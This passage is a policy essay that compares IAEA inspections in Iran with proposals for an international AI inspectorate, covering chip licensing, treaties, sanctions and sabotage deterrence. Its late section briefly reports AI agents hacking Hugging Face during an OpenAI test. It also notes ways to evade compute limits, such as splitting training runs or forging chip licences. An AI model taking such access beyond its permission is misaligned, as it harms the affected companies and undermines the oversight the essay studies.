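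The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expects no action from the Council, because Russia and China hold vetoes. The report to the Council also mattered less because the old UN sanctions had already been back in force for a year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) defended the report mainly as a step that the IAEA's Statute requires and that the Board had to take to remain credible.

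### The position in November and December 2026

On 13 November the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before the 2025 strikes. It still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it worked or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images also showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency had reported such traffic as early as February. Inspectors cannot tell from the images whether the vehicles are there to move uranium, repair the tunnels or do something else.

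The day before, President Trump had said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran, and had moved Vice President Vance from the negotiations to domestic policy. Iran told the IAEA it would not discuss inspections under threat of attack. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the agency condemned the attacks. By the start of December the talks had stalled.

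### Iran's argument and the reply

Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspection impossible and that the agency is blaming the victim. Newsday reported that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board in June that the "legal, technical, and operational foundations" for normal inspection had been destroyed. Iran also fears that inspectors would help its enemies choose targets. In November it told other members there was no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the Board, would not use inspectors' findings "for further attacks". It pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

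That fear has a precedent in Iraq, where American intelligence services used UN weapons inspections to spy on the government, as American officials admitted in 1999. The locations of Natanz and Fordow became public without inspectors revealing them. But Iran's enemies may not know exactly where its uranium is now. An inspector's inventory would list the location of every cylinder, and those enemies could use it to choose targets if it leaked.

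The complaint about political use dates back to the first finding, in 2005, when the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) called the resolution a product of pressure by "certain powers". The charge fits the Board better than the inspectors. In 2026 the United States sponsored Board resolutions demanding access to sites that it had bombed, but this does not show that the inspectors' measurements were wrong.

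The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran admits inspectors when it wants to. Their June statement to the Board, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), cites the visits to Bushehr and the agency's view that no technical or safety obstacle kept inspectors from the other sites. The agency also says that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

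The record of visits supports this reply. Najafi told the Board in June that Iran had opened "all unaffected facilities". The 2025 strikes left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged, including the three units at Bushehr, but inspectors visited only Bushehr in the period covered by the agency's June report. The danger of bombing cannot fully explain the lack of other visits, because attacks had hit the Bushehr site during the war. Monitoring had also begun to break down in 2021, four years before the strikes.

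Iran's request for special rules is more reasonable. In August 2026 Eslami asked for an approved protocol for inspecting damaged sites in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The standard agreements were not written for a country under bombardment, but the Cairo agreement had addressed much of this problem before Iran cancelled it.

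The agency has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities in general terms. Its June report cites resolutions in which its members called an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility a violation of international law, and Grossi has repeatedly said that such facilities must never be attacked. But the agency has no power to protect a site, and accepting its inspectors does not oblige any other government to leave the site alone.

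### What inspectors achieved and what they could not do

Inspectors did well at counting declared material, which is what inspections were designed for. They measured nearly all of Iran's most dangerous uranium until the day the bombing started. After Iran accepted wider access, their samples also revealed work it had hidden. From 2016 to 2018 they confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal, so other governments did not have to rely on Iran's word.

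IAEA inspectors did not discover Natanz or Fordow, and they could not make Iran explain the undeclared sites they did find. They also could not keep the United States in the 2015 nuclear deal. Most importantly, they could not establish whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, because a decision leaves no physical trace for inspectors to sample.

The deal left the agency better informed about nuclear material in Iran, but the bombing did more damage to Iran's plants. Under the deal, Iran's permitted stock was about a tenth of a significant quantity, and inspectors could verify it. After the bombing, Iran had far fewer working centrifuges, but inspectors could not account for more than ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. It is impossible to know whether either would have kept Iran from building a bomb in the long run, because Trump left the deal after less than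 three years and Iran could rebuild what the bombing destroyed.

### Brundage's lesson for AI

Miles Brundage, a former AI policy adviser at OpenAI, wrote his essay on Iran during the strikes of June 2025. He supports an IAEA for AI, and thinks chips would be easier to track than nuclear material because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. He wants the agency to have access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He argues that the IAEA largely had both in Iran, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling".

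He still expects an AI agency to be useful where governments' interests overlap. Almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, and shared, audited minimum standards could assure each country that its rivals were taking some precautions. In Iran's case, governments' interests conflicted. Iran's leaders may have thought a bomb would make them safer, while Israel thought an Iranian bomb would put it in mortal danger, and better measurements could not resolve that conflict.

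Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. In June 2025 the United States and Israel agreed on how much uranium Iran had, but apparently not on whether Iran had decided to turn it into a weapon. He expects similar disputes about AI. Inspectors could probably keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, but tracking the top hundred would be harder, and the top thousand harder still. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing an effort to automate AI research.

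Breakout times could make the problem worse. The Iran deal aimed to give governments about a year to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows, and the most dangerous activities may take months. A 90-day training run would leave time for an inspection and perhaps a negotiation, but switching off a safeguard would not, so inspectors would have to rely on automatic monitoring. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might help, but does not know whether they could do the job, or for which risks.

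Events since June 2025 have strengthened his main argument and weakened one of its premises. He could assume that the agency knew the basic facts about Iran's uranium, but it no longer does, and Iran now openly disputes the agency's neutrality. An AI agency could lose its access and credibility in the same way if a government bombed or sabotaged a data centre the agency had inspected.

Brundage thinks the crisis might never have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in force. That is plausible, and it suggests that an AI inspectorate would depend on its most powerful members keeping a political bargain. Snapback is the part of the 2015 deal most worth copying, because it could stop the United States or China from vetoing penalties against itself. But both would have to accept those penalties in advance, and the clause would need to bind a country that later withdrew.

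## Proposals for an AI agency and its enforcement

The IAEA reports a breach and then waits for governments to act. Several proposals for an AI agency would set the response in advance, usually by making a country's access to chips or markets depend on following the rules.

### Inspecting companies and their data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, follows the nuclear model most closely. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that companies follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. An export treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. The agency would monitor individual companies and computing clusters, concentrating on the five to ten firms that can afford frontier training.

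Most of the monitoring would be remote. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, where they might pick a few racks at random and check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Belfield limits the scope of these visits to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing such secrets.

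If a country broke the rules, members of the chip agreement would stop selling it advanced chips in large quantities until it complied. The agreement would need few members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps in making the chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a chip registry.

Belfield does not expect China to join, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of Chinese spying. The agency would therefore probably begin as a group of American allies, with no right to inspect data centres in China, the country that worries them most. Belfield replies that existing controls already deny China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least let it earn back access to them. That argument has weakened since he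 made it in 2024, because Washington has agreed to let China buy some of those chips for a share of the revenue, without asking it to accept any safety rules.

Belfield proposes building the agency in stages. Government safety institutes would first test AI models and agree on common methods, and international summits would turn those methods into standards. Monitoring would come next, and inspections last. He points out that the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

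### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the regulation of companies to national governments. An International AI Organization would check whether each government had adequate rules and enforced them, and would then certify the country as a whole. The idea comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and leaves aircraft inspections to them. A government without enough experts could ask the AI organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

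Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chain had used AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell chips to that country. A government might have to adopt both measures to keep its own certificate. Punishing a violator normally requires governments to coordinate, and each would rather let the others bear the cost. Under this rule, any government that kept trading with the violator on its own would risk its certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid imposing the punishment.

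This reversal is the best idea in the proposal, but the import ban may be too drastic to use against a large economy. If China lost its certificate and its factories used Chinese AI to design or check their products, the ban would cover much of what China exports, so the organization's board would have strong reasons to overlook a breach. A ban on AI services alone would do less harm to the members and be easier to impose.

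National regulation would also keep foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories, which makes this design the easiest for the United States and China to accept. But each country would have to trust the other's regulator to be strict with companies that the regulator's own government wants to succeed. The scheme covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer. A government could therefore escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

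### Chips that need permission to run

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hardware-based "pause button", with a ceiling on the size of training runs and chips that enforce it. Inspectors from national regulators or an international body would audit chip factories, large data centres and cloud companies' records of their customers, sometimes without notice. Violators could face fines, confiscation of chips and a ban on buying more.

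The most distinctive penalty would be for the licensing authority to refuse to renew a violator's chip licences. Each licence would allow a chip a set number of operations, after which the chip would stop or slow down unless its owner entered a new licence. This would work even in a data centre with no internet connection.

Suppose each licence covers 10²¹ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would use it up in

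10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A 90-day training run on such chips would need three renewals, so the authority would have three chances to stop it. Shorter licences would allow a faster response, but a fault at the authority could then shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the same kind of chip.

Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that chipmakers could introduce a software version within a year, though a capable government might bypass it or forge licences. A tamper-resistant version needs new hardware and several years of research. Developers might also split a large training run into smaller jobs, each under the limit.

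Deciding who issues the licences is harder than the engineering. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a national regulator or a treaty body. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's regulator switch off its data centres. A joint authority could require both governments to approve each renewal, but either could then halt the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

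Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a very low ceiling given that Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

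An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but both countries would also use their own intelligence services, because neither would rely on a neutral inspectorate alone. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, since the treaty restricts research that leads towards superintelligence.

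Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the same working speed as before, a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach the ceiling:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

One hidden cluster would therefore matter little, but a hundred working together could reach the ceiling in 18 days if poor connections between them did not slow the training. The treaty also restricts research that would undermine its verification, and work on better ways of training across distant sites would be an obvious candidate for restriction.

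If a country broke the rules or did not join, members could cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and visa bans and, if these failed, disrupt its AI project. Those threats are credible against a small state. But if the violator were the United States or China, it would hold half the seats on the council, and the other country would have little choice but to negotiate or resume its own development.

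MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up America's lead. They argue that partial restraint would not last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years.

### How each penalty would work

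| Penalty | Who must act | How fast | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off new chips | The few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines | Sales stop within weeks, but the effect takes a year or more | Any essential supplier that keeps selling |
| Import bans | Customs services in every member country | Months | Large trading partners that threaten to retaliate |
| Letting chip licences expire | The licensing authority, by doing nothing | Up to one licence period | Anyone who controls the authority or can break the lock |
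| Sanctions that return automatically | One member to start the process, then every government | About a month, if copied from the Iran deal | No single member, though governments may ignore the sanctions |
| Sabotage | One rival government | Hours to months, depending on preparation | Nobody in law, but the target can defend itself or retaliate |

A chip embargo is the most practical of these because governments already run one. It cannot stop a training run that has started, because the violator keeps the chips it has, but it would reduce the violator's share of the world's computing power over time. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country with 10 percent of it would have 4 percent after one year without new chips and 1.6 percent after two. China could limit the loss by making its own chips. An embargo would have little effect on the United States, because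 American firms design most of the chips, and Taiwan, which makes them, depends on American protection.

Automatic penalties, like those in the Iran nuclear deal's snapback clause, would avoid the long delays that followed the IAEA's finding on North Korea. They work best when the trigger is a measurement, such as the number of operations a cluster has performed. If the trigger is a judgement, such as whether a model is dangerous, the dispute over punishment becomes a dispute over the judgement. A faulty meter could also set off unwanted penalties, so the rule would need to give the accused a short time to explain.

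Countries could also deter one another by threatening sabotage, which requires no treaty. Hatz describes how Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own ruin. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", a country would not try to build superintelligence alone because it would expect rivals to disable its data centres first, by methods that could range from cyberattacks to bombing.

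Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but a saboteur has to strike before the rival succeeds, using incomplete intelligence about what is happening inside a building. A late strike achieves nothing, and a strike based on a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. Copies of the model might also survive elsewhere, much as Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the bombing of its plants.

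Hatz also reports a proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A credible threat of retaliation would weaken the threat of sabotage. Governments may still resort to sabotage if they have no agreement. Inspections would then also help by showing a nervous rival that a data centre was not doing what it feared.

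### Two countries that nobody can compel

The IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, so an AI agency that exempted them, as the NPT exempts nuclear-weapon states, would cover only the remaining 10 percent or so. None of the four designs fully solves this problem, because each leaves out China, relies on national regulators or needs the two rivals to share control.

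An AI treaty could avoid the Security Council veto by relying on trade restrictions, such as the chip and import bans, which governments can impose without the council's permission. The power of the countries that hold the veto is harder to get around. No coalition can force its way into an American or Chinese military data centre, and sanctions on either country would also hurt those who imposed them. Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian analyst who considers an IAEA for AI unlikely, told Lenta.ru that the Pentagon's position remains a significant factor.

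Wasil doubts that an inspectorate can replace the support of national leaders. He notes that governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will threaten global security. He also expects compliance to depend on political leadership, as it did with the Iran deal.

Wasil would ask less of an agreement. He discusses a joint international laboratory that would do the most dangerous AI research while members banned it everywhere else. The ban would have to last only until the laboratory learned how to build such systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on politics. This standard is sensible, but even ten years is more than three times as long as the United States stayed in the Iran deal.

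### How Washington and Moscow inspected each other

Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent than the NPT, because both sides had the weapons and neither could compel the other. For decades the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its soil. The first treaties limiting long-range weapons, in 1972, therefore relied on what each side could observe from outside, mainly with satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991.

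A Cold War dispute over a radar shows how rivals could deal with a breach without a court or a veto. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Washington eventually made its removal a condition of any new treaty on long-range missiles, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. The threat worked because Moscow wanted the new treaty, but the dispute took six years to settle.

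When one side broke these treaties, the usual penalty was that the other side could stop observing the limits too. Nobody could block this, and the injured party could act as soon as it had given notice. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so its failure is weak evidence against inspections between rivals and much better evidence that inspections need to continue for as long as a treaty lasts.

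A promise of mutual restraint would enforce an AI treaty less well than a nuclear one. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. If one had secretly added 50, its force would have grown by 3 percent, and the other could have caught up before the balance changed. A secret AI training run might produce a model that the other side would need months to match. Both countries would therefore want faster warning than any nuclear treaty provided. If inspectors counted chips continuously, each country could at least see a large project before it was finished.

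Missiles were also easier to tell apart from civilian goods. In work on the INF Treaty cited by Hatz, Hickey recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish so that inspectors can check them. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one proved a breach. A ceiling on training is harder to check, because the same data centre can do permitted and prohibited work. Separate buildings for training and for running models would help, although companies could no longer move chips freely between them.

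If the United States and China inspected only each other, everyone else would have to rely on their word. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s, avoid this problem. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, and the IAEA inspects the same plants and draws its own conclusions. Their task was easier because neither country had a bomb and both had recently returned to civilian rule. But the arrangement has lasted more than thirty years, and it would suit AI well. American and Chinese experts could check each other's largest sites while a small international staff watched the process and reported to other governments.

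### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the comparison is misleading. They wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, and that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. They considered AI difficult or impossible to contain because it is software with thousands of ordinary uses. They wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that would release AI products in stages, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the evidence.

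The United Nations has since created a body of the second kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Evidence of loss of control has also grown. During an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was serious, but it does not prove that AI could wipe out humanity. Belfield replies that governments can agree to test models before they agree on the risk, and that the tests will provide the evidence. This argument is reasonable for early inspections but weaker for a treaty that stops frontier development, since governments would have to halt that work before the evidence was complete.

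*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. The article also raises familiar doubts about controlling chips. If open models slightly behind the most advanced ones are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controlling the frontier will achieve less.

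The article's most original argument is that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. A nuclear treaty can therefore prohibit something definite, but an AI treaty has to set a threshold on a continuous scale. A company just below the threshold would have nearly the same abilities as one just above it. This is a strong objection to any single threshold, but it does not rule out limits, because governments regulate many things that vary by degree, including speed and air pollution. AI Frontiers also accepts that superintelligence might bring a sudden advantage, which is the case that worries MIRI.

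AI Frontiers prefers institutions such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is also one of the models for Trager's certification scheme. On this point, the critics object to the nuclear label more than to international oversight. They would still need a way to deal with a government that ignored the standards. Aviation standards work partly because other countries can refuse to let an airline land.

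Critics also point out that private companies build most advanced AI, while governments built the bomb. Inspectors could still examine private companies, but the companies would have more political influence, because a few of them employ most of the experts and can lobby their own governments against the treaty. They also have customers in nearly every country, so the threat of losing a foreign market would put more pressure on them than on a weapons laboratory.

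Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides terms for describing rivalry, deterrence and stability, and examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, because statesmen seriously considered international ownership of nuclear plants in the 1940s.

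The warnings are probably the most useful part. Hatz cites Ord, who found that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Ord concluded that a leading AI project could not count on a long lead in which to work on safety. Ding, whose work the review also covers, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Cooperating on complex safety technology took a good deal of trust because the two sides had to reveal sensitive information. A similar problem would arise if American and Chinese engineers had to design a monitoring chip together.

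Hatz's method limits her defence. She included only works that studied a nuclear case or theory closely and made recommendations for AI, so her sample favours people who thought nuclear history was worth studying. It supports her claim that the history has several uses, but cannot settle whether an IAEA for AI would work. Most of the studies she reviewed stress the IAEA model's limitations, and many advise combining parts of several institutions.

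### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United Nations gained new forums for AI in 2026, but none has the power to inspect. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the scientific panel released a preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres also announced a fund for AI and a network to help countries build expertise. His successor will have to decide how hard to push for more.

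AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September. On 21 September the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. They asked for cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). These requests were much more limited than Altman's 2023 call for an inspectorate.

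Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, urged each country to act without waiting for a treaty. He wanted countries to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. Losing access to a large market such as the European Union is a real threat to a company, but a small country that imposed a ban alone would mostly deprive its own citizens of the company's products.

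Britain has offered to bring the two sides together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The G20 is promising because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a text. Stan (2026), in *Rise to this moment*, reports that in his first UN speech Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, which will make it harder for Beijing to see Britain as neutral.

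On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes it as the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. A day earlier, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute had warned Burnham in a letter that there were "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. In the letter, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), they added that no reliable evidence shows current techniques can make more capable systems safe.

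The compact's independent checks and incident reports would fit the early stages of Belfield's plan and could give governments some practice in sharing information before they argued about inspectors. To become an IAEA for AI, though, the compact would also need a right of access and a consequence for breaking the rules, neither of which Burnham has announced.

The American position remains the larger obstacle. On 2 October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. The same day, he announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six big American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A voluntary accord can be a useful start, but the companies can leave it, and it gives China no way to check what they are doing.

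In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had said the same about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it will work. It would be very hard to verify, since an inspector cannot tell from a weapon or a computer whether a person will make the decision in wartime. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but neither leader has proposed one.

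China objects to US-led arrangements. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, promised closer coordination on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacked the declaration in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A group that coordinates chip supply could one day enforce a safety agreement by withholding chips, as Belfield suggests. For now, Pax Silica's stated aim is to secure the supply for its own members, and China has little reason to treat it as the beginning of a shared inspectorate.
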